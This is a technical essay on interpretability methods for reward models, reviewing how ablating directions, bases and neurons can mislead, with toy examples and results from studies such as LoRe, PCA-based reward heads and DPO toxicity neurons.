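The final hidden state is the sum of the token embedding and the outputs of every attention and MLP block. Nadaf multiplies each term by w, which splits the reward exactly into one contribution per block. These contributions describe only one completed run, because removing something early changes the inputs to all later blocks and therefore their contributions. For one pair of responses in Skywork, replacing the output of the first MLP moved the reward by about 30 points, although that block's direct contribution was unremarkable. The average gap between responses for that type of pair is only 6.4 points.

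The effects of separate ablations may not add up, even with only two directions. Suppose a response has a value of 1 on both axis 1 and axis 2, and a later layer adds one point of reward if either value is above zero. Removing either axis alone leaves the reward unchanged, but removing both lowers it by one point. Single ablations don't reveal this redundancy. If the later layer instead requires both values to be above zero, removing either axis alone lowers the reward by one point, and so does removing both.

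The last-layer formula is exact only for hidden states taken after the normalisation step that, as Nadaf notes, precedes the head. In Llama models, this step divides the hidden state by the root mean square of its entries and then applies learned scales, which this example omits. In the toy model, h = (3, 4, 5) has a root mean square of 4.08, so the reward is 10/4.08 = 2.45. The head gives axis 3 no weight, but removing that axis before the normalisation lowers the root mean square to 2.89, which raises the reward by 41% to 3.46. In 4,096 dimensions, most single directions make up too little of the hidden state's length to have this effect, but a few with unusually large components might.

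Removing v only at layer 16 tests whether the reward depends on v at that layer, but later layers may recompute the concept from other information and write it back. To prevent this, Jalal-Kamali projected out the same direction at all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, which tests whether the model can do without that direction altogether. This test is more thorough, but it also assumes that the direction, which came from layer 40, means the same thing at every layer, and that may not hold at layer 5 or 75.

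### What to measure

For most concepts the natural measure is the reward margin on matched pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt that differ only in the concept. At the last layer, removing v lowers the margin between responses 1 and 2 by

(v·(h₁ − h₂))(w·v)

Margins cancel any reward that both responses receive for other reasons, but they depend on the model's scale. In Nadaf's data, average margins ranged from 4.5 to 9.4 points in Skywork and from 0.02 to 0.10 in ArmoRM, so the two models have to be compared using proportions. Dividing the change in margin by the original margin gives 1 when the ablation removes the preference completely. This ratio is erratic for pairs whose original margin is close to zero, so it is safer to add up the changes over many pairs before dividing.

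Ranking accuracy is how often the model scores the better response higher. It is closer to practical use, but it changes only when a margin changes sign, so it can stay almost the same even when margins change a lot. Fein and colleagues measured both on RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses. When they removed the directions for answer position from Skywork-Qwen-8B, the average margin fell from 10.7 to 6.9 points, while accuracy fell from 85.4% to 85.3%. In another Skywork model, removing the hedging direction cut the average margin from 20.2 to 5.2 points, but accuracy changed by no more than 0.6 percentage points in any of the three Skywork models they tested.

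They take the narrower margins as a sign that the edit removed spurious influences on the reward. That may be right, but ablating a direction that overlaps strongly with w would also shrink margins of every kind, and roughly uniform shrinkage leaves most rankings unchanged. Telling these explanations apart requires measuring the effect on other concepts. *Causal Abstraction* counts the erasure of a concept as successful only if the targeted behaviour degrades and other behaviours stay the same. For hedging, the margin between hedged and direct answers should shrink, while the margin between correct and incorrect answers that hedge equally should not. If both shrink, the two concepts are entangled along v.

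### How concentrated is the effect?

"A few directions" needs a number. Choose a basis, remove each of its directions separately, and write eᵢ for the absolute change in the margin when direction i goes. Sort these from largest to smallest. One measure of concentration is how many directions it takes to reach half of the total. Another is the participation ratio,

PR = (Σ eᵢ)² / Σ eᵢ²

The participation ratio equals 1 if a single direction has all the effect, and n if n directions share it equally. The same formulas work for the reward of a single response. In the toy model the effects are 6, 4 and 0, so one direction is enough to account for half of the total effect, and the participation ratio is 100/52, or about 1.9.

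Absolute values matter because contributions of opposite sign can cancel. Effects of +6, −5 and +1 sum to 2, so the first direction would account for three times the total. With absolute values, the total is 12, the first direction accounts for half of it, and the participation ratio is 2.3.

A participation ratio is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If the weights of w and the differences between two hidden states were unrelated, normally distributed random numbers, the ratio over 4,096 neurons would be about 1,660, or 41% of the maximum. A value near this is expected without any special structure, so it isn't evidence that the concept depends on 1,660 particular neurons. The ratio also depends on the basis. In a basis that includes the direction of w, the toy model's whole reward of 10 lies along that direction, and the participation ratio is 1.

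Single effects do not add up in earlier layers, so a removal curve is a better measure there. The directions are ranked by their single effects on one set of pairs, and the curve plots how much of the margin remains on a separate set after removing the top one, the top two, the top four and so on. The separate set matters because among thousands of directions, some will have a large effect on any given sample by luck. A localised concept gives a steep drop followed by a flat line. Removing the same number of directions in random order gives a baseline.

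### Controls

Any damage to a network may change its output, so an ablation needs to be compared with damage to something else. Most studies use random directions for this. In Jalal-Kamali's experiment, Llama-3.3-70B asked a clarifying question in response to 21 of 50 unseen prompts. Removing the fitted direction reduced this to 9, while removing a random direction reduced it to 19. When the two halves of the data were swapped, the count was 23 without ablation, 5 after removing the fitted direction and 23 after removing a random one. The fitted direction clearly matters for this behaviour, although the model still asked some clarifying questions without it in both runs.

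A random direction is still a weak control. In Jalal-Kamali's experiment, the random and fitted directions both had length one, but projection subtracts v·h times the direction, and v·h is tiny for a random v. At layer 40, the typical hidden state had a length of 12.1, and in 8,192 dimensions a random direction would remove only about 0.13 of that. The random ablation did change the wording of most responses, but this doesn't show that the two ablations were similar in size, because a small numerical change can change which word is chosen, after which the rest of the text diverges.

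A fairer control subtracts the same amount from each response's h as the ablation does, but along a random direction u instead of the fitted direction v, giving h − (v·h)u. This is still rather lenient at the last layer, because a random u is almost at right angles to w and hardly affects the reward. A harder test is to remove the direction of an unrelated concept, again with the size matched. If removing a formatting direction reduces the hedging penalty as much as removing the hedging direction does, the result is little evidence about hedging.

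The remaining controls test the direction itself. One, used by Jalal-Kamali, is to fit it on two separate halves of the data and compute the cosine between the results, which shows whether the method finds the same direction twice. Testing on unseen prompts guards against directions that fit one sample by chance. For the reason given above, unseen prompts in the old template are not enough for a difference-of-means direction at the last layer. The test pairs should also express the concept in new words, such as "this may be wrong" at the end of an answer instead of "I'm not entirely sure" at the start.

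## Does the verdict depend on which set of directions is ablated?

The toy reward model with w = (2, 1, 0) gives the response h = (3, 4, 5) a reward of 10, of which axis 1 contributes 6 points and axis 2 contributes 4. Neither axis accounts for the reward alone, so the reward looks spread out. Now turn the first two axes by 45 degrees, so that they point along (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2. Their contributions become

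(7/√2)(3/√2) = 10.5 and (−1/√2)(1/√2) = −0.5

and one direction accounts for nearly everything. With an axis along w itself, the contributions are 10 and 0. The model and its scores are the same in all three cases.

| Basis | Contributions | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Original axes | 6, 4, 0 | 1.9 |
| First two axes turned by 45 degrees | 10.5, −0.5, 0 | 1.1 |
| One axis along w | 10, 0, 0 | 1 |
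| Axes turned until all contribute equally | 3.33, 3.33, 3.33 | 3 |

The equal split in the last row is always possible. If one axis contributes more than the average and another contributes less, rotating the pair by 90 degrees swaps their contributions, so at some angle in between, one of them contributes exactly the average. That axis can then be fixed and the step repeated with the others until all contributions are equal. In 4,096 dimensions, the same margin therefore has a participation ratio of 1 in one basis and 4,096 in another. A random basis gives a value between about 1,300 and 1,660, whatever the concept.

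The choice of basis therefore needs some justification other than the result it gives. Nadaf calls w the "natural axis" for every question about a reward model's internals. Using w is reasonable for measuring reward, but it cannot separate length, hedging and correctness because it puts them all on one axis. Other candidates are the axes on which the network's non-linear functions act, the directions along which hidden states vary most, directions that are rarely active (which sparse autoencoders look for), and directions that a constraint fixes during training.

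### Neurons

*SliceGPT* (2024), which presents a method for shrinking language models, proves that one can rotate a transformer's hidden states without changing its output, provided one adjusts the surrounding weights to compensate. The normalisation between blocks allows this because a rotation leaves the root mean square unchanged. The learned scales that follow could interfere, but *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that one can absorb them into the next layer's weights. If Q is the rotation, the hidden state h becomes Qh and the reward head w becomes Qw. The reward stays the same because (Qw)·(Qh) = w·h.

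Every Llama-based reward model therefore has countless rotated versions that give every response the same score. Removing neuron 7 from the hidden state might lower a response's score by two points in one version and leave it unchanged in another. The effect of removing a single hidden-state neuron thus depends on the rotation, which has no influence on what the model rewards.

The argument fails at an MLP's non-linear function. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026), which uses rotations to hide users' data from a server, can only reorder the neurons there. This makes neurons inside MLPs a better-justified basis than entries of the hidden state. Some older transformers also have one special direction between layers, (1, 1, …, 1), because their normalisation subtracts the average of all entries.

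This symmetry does not fully hold in trained networks. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that in a language model with 200 million parameters, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 hidden-state entries in a typical layer sometimes took extreme values. If the model stored features in random directions, the entries of a hidden state would look normally distributed, with a kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of 3. The actual kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when the hidden states were rotated at random.

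They then looked for the cause of the outliers. Changing the normalisation did not remove them, and models trained with random rotations between layers performed as well as ordinary ones. This left them suspecting Adam, the usual optimiser, which rescales each parameter's update separately. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, uses a thought experiment to show how Adam differs from plain gradient descent. If one rotates a network's parameters, trains it and rotates them back, plain gradient descent gives the same network as training without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one.

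So hidden-state neurons may be special because of how the optimiser works, which is no reason to expect them to match concepts. Outlier neurons with very large values could still mislead an ablation study, because removing one also changes the normalisation and may therefore affect every concept at once. If the same few neurons dominate for length, hedging and correctness, the low participation ratios probably reflect these outliers.

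### Reward bases learned from many users

One can also learn a basis from preference data. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, do this to adapt a reward model to individual users. They freeze Skywork-Reward, take its final hidden state h, and learn a matrix V with K columns, each of which is a vector with 4,096 entries. User u has a list of K weights, w_u, and the reward is

r_u = h·(V w_u)

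The vector V w_u is that user's reward head. All users share V and differ only in their weights, which lie on a simplex, meaning they are non-negative and sum to one. Bose and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry loss to learn V and the weights jointly, and choose K, between 2 and 50, by testing on held-out data. For a new user they keep V fixed and fit only the K weights, which takes few examples.

Bose and colleagues report 71.0% accuracy for LoRe on PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries, compared with 62.5% for a single head trained on everyone's preferences. These results are hard to trust because of a fault that Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. LoRe's released code formatted preferred responses as plain text and rejected ones as Python lists, with brackets and quotation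 marks, so the model could pick the preferred response by its punctuation. Correcting this lowered held-out accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the original reward model. Bose and colleagues confirmed privately that the fault had affected their published numbers, but neither figure matches the published 71.0%, so the size of the effect is unclear.

With the fault, every column of V converged on the direction that encoded the formatting. Ablating that direction would presumably have wiped out the accuracy, and an experimenter could have concluded that human preferences are localised in one direction. Eldagla and colleagues also found that an option meant to pull V towards the pretrained reward head mistakenly loaded a column from an internal layer instead.

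Later methods have kept the general design. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes each function in its basis as scoring a distinct style, such as conciseness or formality. Setting one weight to zero would remove the preference for conciseness only if the data determined the individual columns, which in general they do not.

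### Why a single column has no fixed meaning

Suppose for now that the weights can take any value, including negative ones. Choose any invertible K × K matrix R, replace V with VR, and replace every user's weights w_u with R⁻¹w_u. Then

(VR)(R⁻¹w_u) = V(RR⁻¹)w_u = V w_u

Every user's head stays the same, so every score and the Bradley–Terry loss do too, but the columns may be completely different. The rows below show how this affects ablation in the toy model. Each row gives the same head, (2, 1, 0), and a reward of 10 for h = (3, 4, 5).

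| Columns of V | Weights | Contribution of column 1 | Contribution of column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | 1 and 1 | 6 | 4 |
| (2, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 0) | 0 and 1 | 0 | 10 |
| (10, 10, 0) and (−8, −9, 0) | 1 and 1 | 70 | −60 |

Deleting column 1 causes a drop of 6, 0 or 70 points, depending on which of these equivalent versions training happened to reach. The drop is therefore not evidence about the preferences the model learned. A column's cosine similarity to a concept is equally uninformative because, as Eldagla and colleagues point out, a suitable R can give it any value without changing a prediction.

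The same freedom caused a practical problem in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025). Either the weights or the basis functions tended to become very large during training, which hurt performance, so they added a penalty on the squared length of each user's weights. This discourages extreme scales, but it doesn't determine the rotation of the basis, because a rotation leaves that length unchanged.

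Stronger assumptions can still fail to determine the individual axes. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tries to separate what should affect the reward from what should not. It proves that, under several conditions on the data and the learned representation, one can recover the reward-relevant part up to an invertible transformation. That would be enough to remove the whole part, but not to remove one of its axes.

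### Do non-negative weights fix the columns?

LoRe's simplex constraint rules out many choices of R but still leaves infinitely many, so it doesn't make R identifiable. Eldagla and colleagues suggest otherwise when they write that they lose identifiability by dropping the constraint.

If the columns are (4, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), a user with weights 0.5 and 0.5 again has the head (2, 1, 0), and the columns contribute 6 and 4 points. Because the weights are non-negative and sum to one, every user's head lies on the line segment between the two columns. Extending the segment by half its length at each end gives the columns (6, −1, 0) and (−2, 3, 0). The new segment contains the old one, so every user can keep the same head with new weights that still satisfy the constraint. This user's weights are still 0.5 and 0.5, but the columns now contribute 7 and 3 points. If the segment is ten times as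 long as the original, they contribute 15 and −5.

The same enlargement works with any number of columns, and LoRe's published loss has no term that favours a smaller shape. With two columns, the constraint fixes the line on which the users' heads lie, and hence the direction in which users differ, but not the value of either column.

The constraint also makes deletion ambiguous. If we set the first weight to zero in the original version, the remaining column contributes 4 points. But the weights now sum to 0.5, and rescaling them to sum to one doubles the reward to 8. Both seem reasonable ways to remove a column, and they give this user the same ranking of responses but different margins.

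The constraint also limits what the model can represent. With one column, all users get the same head. Eldagla and colleagues tested this on artificial users, some of whom liked what others disliked. LoRe with one column scored 50.9%, about chance, while their own method, which allows negative weights, scored 89.0%. LoRe needed a second column to reach 88.8%.

### Right angles and variance

If the columns must be perpendicular and of length one, they can still be rotated or reflected. That leaves too much freedom, since the 45-degree turn and the axis along w both meet the requirement. Principal component analysis (PCA) removes most of this freedom by ordering the directions by variance. The first component is the direction along which the data vary most, the second is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to the first, and so on.

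Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, apply this to reward models and call the result Decomposed Reward Models. They ran a frozen model on 550,000 preference pairs, subtracted the rejected response's hidden state from the preferred one's, and used each principal component of the differences as a reward head. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so each head could reward a property or penalise it. The sign doesn't affect projection, because the direction appears twice and the signs cancel.

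Their mathematical case for using variance is weak. They approximate the gradient of the Bradley–Terry objective for small margins, assume that the differences average to zero, and arrive at

cΣw = 2λw

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the differences, λ > 0 is the strength of a penalty on large weights, and c is a constant. They conclude that w lies along a principal component. But c comes from the slope of 1 − σ(x) at zero, which is −1/4, and a covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The only solution is therefore w = 0, because differences that average to zero contain no average preference to learn. If their mean is m instead, and Σ is the uncentred average of the differences' outer products, the same approximation gives

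w = 2(Σ + 8λI)⁻¹m

where I is the identity matrix. For a given mean, this puts less weight on directions with high variance, which is the opposite of what PCA favours.

The experiments are more encouraging. In a small reward model built on Gemma-2B, component 9 (counting from zero) alone scored 96.4% on pairs that tested humour, compared with 69.0% for an ordinary trained head. Component 12 was best for storytelling and linguistic creativity. Luo and colleagues picked the best of 100 components for each attribute, and some attributes had little more than 80 test examples. But the best of 100 heads that guessed at random would reach only about 64%, so luck can't explain the humour result.

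Testing a component alone is nearly the reverse of ablation, because it discards every other direction. It shows that the component is enough for an attribute, but not that the attribute depends on it. Component 9 was also the best for user-friendliness, tied with component 26 at 79.8%. Removing component 9 might therefore damage both humour and user-friendliness, while leaving user-friendliness available in component 26.

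A comparison with random heads also weakens the case that the components are meaningful, because a basis can help fit preferences even if none of its axes corresponds to a concept. Luo and colleagues adapted mixtures of 100 heads to each attribute using five examples. On the Gemma model, average accuracy was 71.4% for the single trained head, 84.8% for the better of two kinds of random head, and 90.0% for principal components. About 70% of the improvement over the single head came from having many varied directions to choose from. On a larger Llama model, the share was closer to a third.

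Perpendicular axes also can't match concepts whose directions overlap. In the earlier model, length points along (1, 0), correctness points along (0.6, 0.8), and w = (1, 0.5). If half of the differences between responses are one unit of length and half are one unit of correctness, with either sign equally likely, the first principal component is (0.89, 0.45), halfway between the two concepts, and the second is (0.45, −0.89). Ablating the first removes the entire reward for both concepts, while ablating the second changes nothing. PCA therefore gives a single direction of general quality, although length and correctness have different directions.

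PCA gives the same directions each time it is run on the same data, unless two components have nearly equal variances. Noise then determines how those two axes are rotated within their plane. The components may also change with different preference data, even if the reward model stays the same.

### Deleting a weight or projecting out a direction

"Removing column k" can mean setting its weight to zero, or projecting its direction out of the hidden state. Write v_k for the column, a_k for the user's weight on it, and v̂_k for the column rescaled to length one. Setting the weight to zero lowers the reward by

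a_k(v_k·h)

while projection lowers it by

(v̂_k·h)(v̂_k·V w_u)

The second expression contains the user's whole head, so it includes reward that other columns contribute along v_k. The two expressions are equal if the columns are perpendicular. They differ in the version of the toy model with columns (2, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 0) and weights 0 and 1. Deleting column 1 changes nothing, because its weight is zero. Projecting it out removes axis 1 from the hidden state and lowers the reward by 6 points, all of which came from column 2.

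The effect of zeroing a weight depends entirely on the arbitrary choice of R. The effect of projecting out a given direction depends only on that direction and the user's head, not on how V is written. But the direction then has to come from somewhere other than the columns of V, for example from pairs of responses that differ in one concept.

### Removing what is individual about each user

Reward Basis Decomposition, the method that Eldagla and colleagues propose, avoids interpreting columns. It splits each user's weights into a part shared by everyone, w̄, and a personal part, δ_u, so that the user's head is

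V w̄ + V δ_u

Both terms stay the same under any R, so removing either one is meaningful. Eldagla and colleagues fitted this model to final hidden states from Skywork-Reward, with penalties on the lengths of both terms. They used PRISM and 200 users from Community Alignment, another collection of individual preferences, with a median of 225 pairs per user.

On Community Alignment, setting every personal term δ_u to zero lowered held-out accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points, so the shared head accounts for all of the measurable accuracy. Removing the penalty on the personal terms made no difference, so the penalty does not explain this result. Personal terms also did not help with new users, and fitting them to five pairs lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. The shared head was about 3 points more accurate than the pretrained head, while the corrected version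 of LoRe was about 3 points less accurate than the pretrained head.

A negative result like this could mean that the method can't detect individual preferences. To check, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users with known, conflicting preferences. A direction fitted to each user predicted 91% of held-out choices, compared with 52% for one direction fitted to everyone. In a second test, they planted opposite preferences in the PRISM hidden states, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can evidently find strong differences, but they acknowledge that it might miss differences that are weaker or not linear in these hidden states.

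Any linear head is a single direction, so fitting one to shared preferences does not show that those preferences are localised. The direction can also depend on which users the head is fitted to. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted a shared head to each. The two heads had a cosine similarity of 0.372, but their scores had a correlation of 0.92, and their accuracies in predicting the second half's choices differed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

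This can happen when hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose their standard deviation is 10 along axis 1 and 1 along axis 2. The heads (1, 3) and (1, −3) point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.8. But axis 1 dominates both scores, so their correlation is 0.83. Most of each head's length comes from its component along axis 2, which hardly affects the ranking.

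The verdict of an ablation can then depend on which head one tests. Let A and B be the heads from the two halves, rescaled to length one, and assume that their scores are equally spread out. Projecting A out of the hidden states reduces A's scores to zero, so the preferences look perfectly localised. B's scores change from s_B to s_B − 0.372 s_A, which still correlates at about 0.98 with s_B. When tested with B, the preferences therefore look almost intact, even though A and B agreed on most rankings before the ablation.

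### The direction depends on who wrote the examples

Projecting out a concept's own direction avoids choosing a whole basis, but that direction may not be unique either. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) compared the difference-of-means direction with a principal component from the same examples, for five traits such as formality and politeness in two chat models. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but adding either direction to the hidden state had similar effects on the models' answers. This similarity could also mean that both directions do very little, which seems the likelier explanation when they point in partly opposite directions, as they did for sentiment in Llama.

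Their theoretical argument is sound and holds exactly at the reward head. Adding (1, 0, 0) to the toy model's hidden state raises the reward by 2 points, and so does adding (1, 0, 1), because w is zero on axis 3. But projecting out the first direction lowers the reward by 6 points, whereas projecting out the second, after rescaling it to length one, lowers it by (8/√2)(2/√2) = 8. So two directions can have the same effect when added but different effects when removed, and neither test shows which one is the concept's direction.

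Difference-of-means directions depend heavily on the text used to compute them. Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write contrasting responses for six concepts from identical prompts, then computed directions in Skywork-Reward from each model's responses. The mean cosine between the two writers' directions was only 0.667. To check for noise, they also split each writer's examples in half and compared the directions from the two halves, which had cosines between 0.85 and 0.99.

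| Concept | Cosine between the two writers' directions | Length of one direction left after projecting out the other |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | −0.248 | 97% |
| Confidence | 0.758 | 65% |
| Fluency | 0.775 | 63% |
| Diversity | 0.831 | 56% |
| Formatting | 0.930 | 37% |
| Creativity | 0.953 | 30% |

The last column is √(1 − c²), where c is the cosine between the two writers' directions. The directions are most similar for creativity, but even there, projecting out one leaves 30% of the other's length. For repetition it leaves almost all of it, although both sets of examples looked correct on inspection. Each writer presumably makes other consistent changes along with the concept, which would explain why splitting one writer's examples in half doesn't reveal the problem. An ablation should therefore be tested on examples from a different writer than the one whose examples supplied the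 direction.

This may also explain why two studies of the same version of Skywork disagree. Nadaf found a cosine of 0.34 between the agreement direction and the reward head, while Eldagla and colleagues found −0.40 for sycophancy. The two labels may not mean quite the same thing, but the opposite signs suggest that at least one direction encodes much besides agreement with the user.

Different concepts can also end up with nearly the same direction. Eldagla and colleagues measured the effective rank (the exponential of the entropy of the singular values) of a library of eleven concept directions. It would be 1 if all eleven directions were identical and would rise to 11 if they were perpendicular and equal in length. The library's effective rank was 3.48. Five concepts related to general quality had an effective rank of 1.54, and the directions for safety and values had a cosine of 0.98,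 so projecting out either one would leave about 20% of the other's length.

Eldagla and colleagues recommend naming the model that wrote the examples, or averaging the direction over several writers. For ablation, one could also project out every writer's direction at once, though this would remove more of the other concepts.

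## What has ablating single neurons shown, and when does ablation mislead?

Removing a single neuron, one of the older forms of the test, avoids this dependence on who wrote the examples. Researchers first argued over its results in image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into classes such as "cat" and "lorry". Several of the mistakes they found can also spoil a study of reward models.

### Selective neurons in image classifiers

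Some neurons in an image classifier respond strongly to one class and hardly at all to the rest. One might expect these neurons to matter more than neurons that respond a little to everything. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by giving each unit a selectivity score. (A unit is a neuron or, in convolutional networks, a feature map, which applies one filter across the whole picture.) The score is

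s = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's mean activity for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activity for all other classes. A unit with means of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.8. They then set each unit to zero in turn and measured the damage. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm.

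Morcos and colleagues also removed many units at once, in random order. Of 200 networks with the same design and training photographs, the five that generalised best withstood this better than the five that generalised worst. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, were also more fragile. The researchers suggest that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so a random removal is more likely to hit something important. If the same holds for reward models, a steep drop after removing a few neurons could indicate overfitting rather than a localised concept.

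Zhou and colleagues replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) that average accuracy hides the damage. They confirmed that removing one unit hardly changes accuracy over all classes, but found that it often significantly reduces accuracy on a few of them, and that selectivity predicts this damage reasonably well. With 1,000 classes, a unit whose removal lowered accuracy on one class by 50 percentage points would lower the average by only 0.05 points, and gains in other classes can offset even that. However, the review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) puts the correlation between selectivity and the largest drop in any one class at only about 0.22 in magnitude, because many highly selective units turned out to be unimportant.

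Both groups can be right, since they measured different things. A reward model's overall benchmark accuracy can hide a neuron's effect on one concept, just as average accuracy over classes can hide its effect on one class. For example, ablating a neuron that affects only the score for hedging might not noticeably change benchmark accuracy, but it would change the score margins between paired responses that differ in hedging.

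Ablation cannot show whether a network needs selective units in the first place, because it tests a network that has already learned to use them. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos instead added a term to the training loss that controls how selective the units become, and concluded that selectivity can be harmful. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) later found that selectivity does matter in the first epochs of training, a role that ablating the finished network cannot reveal. Similarly, if removing a neuron ends a reward model's length bias, that model relies on the neuron for the bias, but the same training data might still produce a length bias in a network without such a neuron.

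### Toxicity neurons and preference training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss, but replaces the reward model's score for a response with the logarithm of the ratio between the new model's probability for that response and the original model's. In 2024, Lee and colleagues suggested that DPO makes language models less toxic by dampening a few "toxic" MLP neurons.

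Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity comes from those neurons. They trained a probe to recognise toxic text and, in each of four models, picked the 256 MLP neurons whose output vectors had the highest cosine with the probe's direction. They then set these neurons to their average activations from after DPO and left the rest of the original model unchanged. Setting the neurons to zero would instead have tested how much toxicity depends on them altogether. A classifier then scored the model's continuations of 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

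| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 neurons changed | Share of DPO's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |

The share is largest in GPT-2 Medium, where it is a quarter of the reduction. Yang and colleagues included this model to compare their results with Lee and colleagues' claims.

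They found that DPO shifts almost all MLP neurons slightly. Just over half of these shifts reduce the output along the toxic direction, and the others increase it. Setting all the toxicity-reducing neurons to their post-DPO activations lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and achieved 85% of DPO's reduction in Llama and 94% in Gemma. The reduction can exceed DPO's because this test leaves out the neurons whose shifts increase the output along the toxic direction.

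The neuron test therefore indicates that DPO's effect is distributed. But Yang and colleagues also subtracted a multiple of the probe's direction from the last layer's hidden states, and this alone achieved 50% to 94% of DPO's reduction. This doesn't prove that DPO works through that direction, but it fits the earlier warning that an effect spread over many neurons may still lie mostly along one direction.

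### Value neurons

Recent papers use "value neuron" in two senses. In the first, it means a neuron linked to human values, such as those in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's classification. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (2026) picks neurons whose output vectors point most strongly with or against a value's direction, and *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) amplifies such neurons rather than removing them. The second sense comes from reinforcement learning, where value means expected reward, and is closer to what a reward model computes. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) report ablation results for value neurons of this second kind in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*.

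Xu and colleagues trained a small two-layer probe to predict, from a language model's hidden state, whether the model would answer a question correctly. They ranked the entries of the hidden state by the total size of the probe's weights on them. The probe predicted about as well with fewer than 1% of the entries. They then set the top 1% to zero, one layer at a time, in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for reasoning. Its accuracy on the MATH500 maths problems fell from 75.2% to 37.0%, 13.6%, 29.4% and 1.2% for layers 2, 3, 4 and 5. Zeroing a random 1% never took accuracy below 73.4%. Zeroing the top 1% from a similar probe that predicted the next token did no harm.

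The entries clearly matter, but it is less clear that this is because they encode expected reward. Xu and colleagues' main evidence is that removing them in layer 2 hardly changed factual recall, which rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one test and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. But mild general damage could also hurt maths much more than recall, because a maths answer takes many steps and a factual answer is often only a name. If the damage left each step with a 98% chance of being right, a 50-step solution would succeed 36% of the time and a one-step answer 98%.

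Xu and colleagues also warn that their neurons may overlap with outlier entries, and removing those would disturb the normalisation. In layer 3, removing entries chosen by Wanda, a pruning method that takes activation size into account, lowered performance by 27 points. The next-token ablation was harmless, which is some evidence against this explanation, since a similar probe should have picked up the outliers too. A more direct test would check whether removing value neurons disturbs the model's confidence in its answers more than its ability to find those answers.

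### Redundant copies

If neurons a and b both have the value 1 and the reward is r = max(a, b), the reward changes only if both are removed, as in the earlier example with two axes.

Training can encourage such copies. Dropout, a common training technique, switches off a random fraction of neurons at each step, which disrupts a network less if it stores information in several places. Morcos and colleagues trained digit classifiers with dropout on shuffled labels. The networks' performance barely dropped until the fraction of removed neurons exceeded the dropout fraction, then fell quickly. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes another study from 2018, in which removing selective units one at a time showed no benefit from having them, but removing several together showed a mild benefit.

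Redundancy can affect even a network designed to have readable neurons. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) describes a 125-million-parameter language model whose MLP units compute "A and B" or "A and not B" from two inputs between 0 and 1. Extra terms in the training loss push these inputs towards 0 or 1. Many of the units are easy to read. In a deep layer, one "A and B" unit detects line breaks perfectly, and the best unit for detecting digits has an AUC of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But setting any single "A and B" unit to zero barely changes the model's loss. Setting all of them to zero raises the loss by 0.65 nats, which means the model gives the correct next token about half as much probability as before.

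If ablating any single unit has almost no effect, the units may be copies of one another, or each may make a tiny contribution to a shared result. To tell these apart, Oskin removed the output of all "A and B" units in one layer, then restored only the part lying along r directions. In the first layer, r = 4 recovered 95% of the effect. The units there compute only a few different things, with about 180 units for each. Near the end of the network it took about 256 directions, which Oskin takes as a sign of a distributed code.

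The first-layer result is convincing, but the deep-layer result is less so, because 256 separate concepts with one unit each would also need 256 directions. Oskin adds that no single unit closely matches any of the operations found in the deep layers, with correlations of only 0.4 to 0.7 for the best unit. But correlations would also be low if the method used to find these operations mixes units that do different jobs, as principal components can mix length with correctness. The results also come from a single training run of a small model.

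Oskin then trained a version with a penalty on units that are active together. One concept that had involved 562 units could then be edited through a single unit, with no measured loss of quality. How localised a concept looks therefore depends partly on how the model is trained, as it did with Leavitt and Morcos's training term.

### Later layers fill the gap

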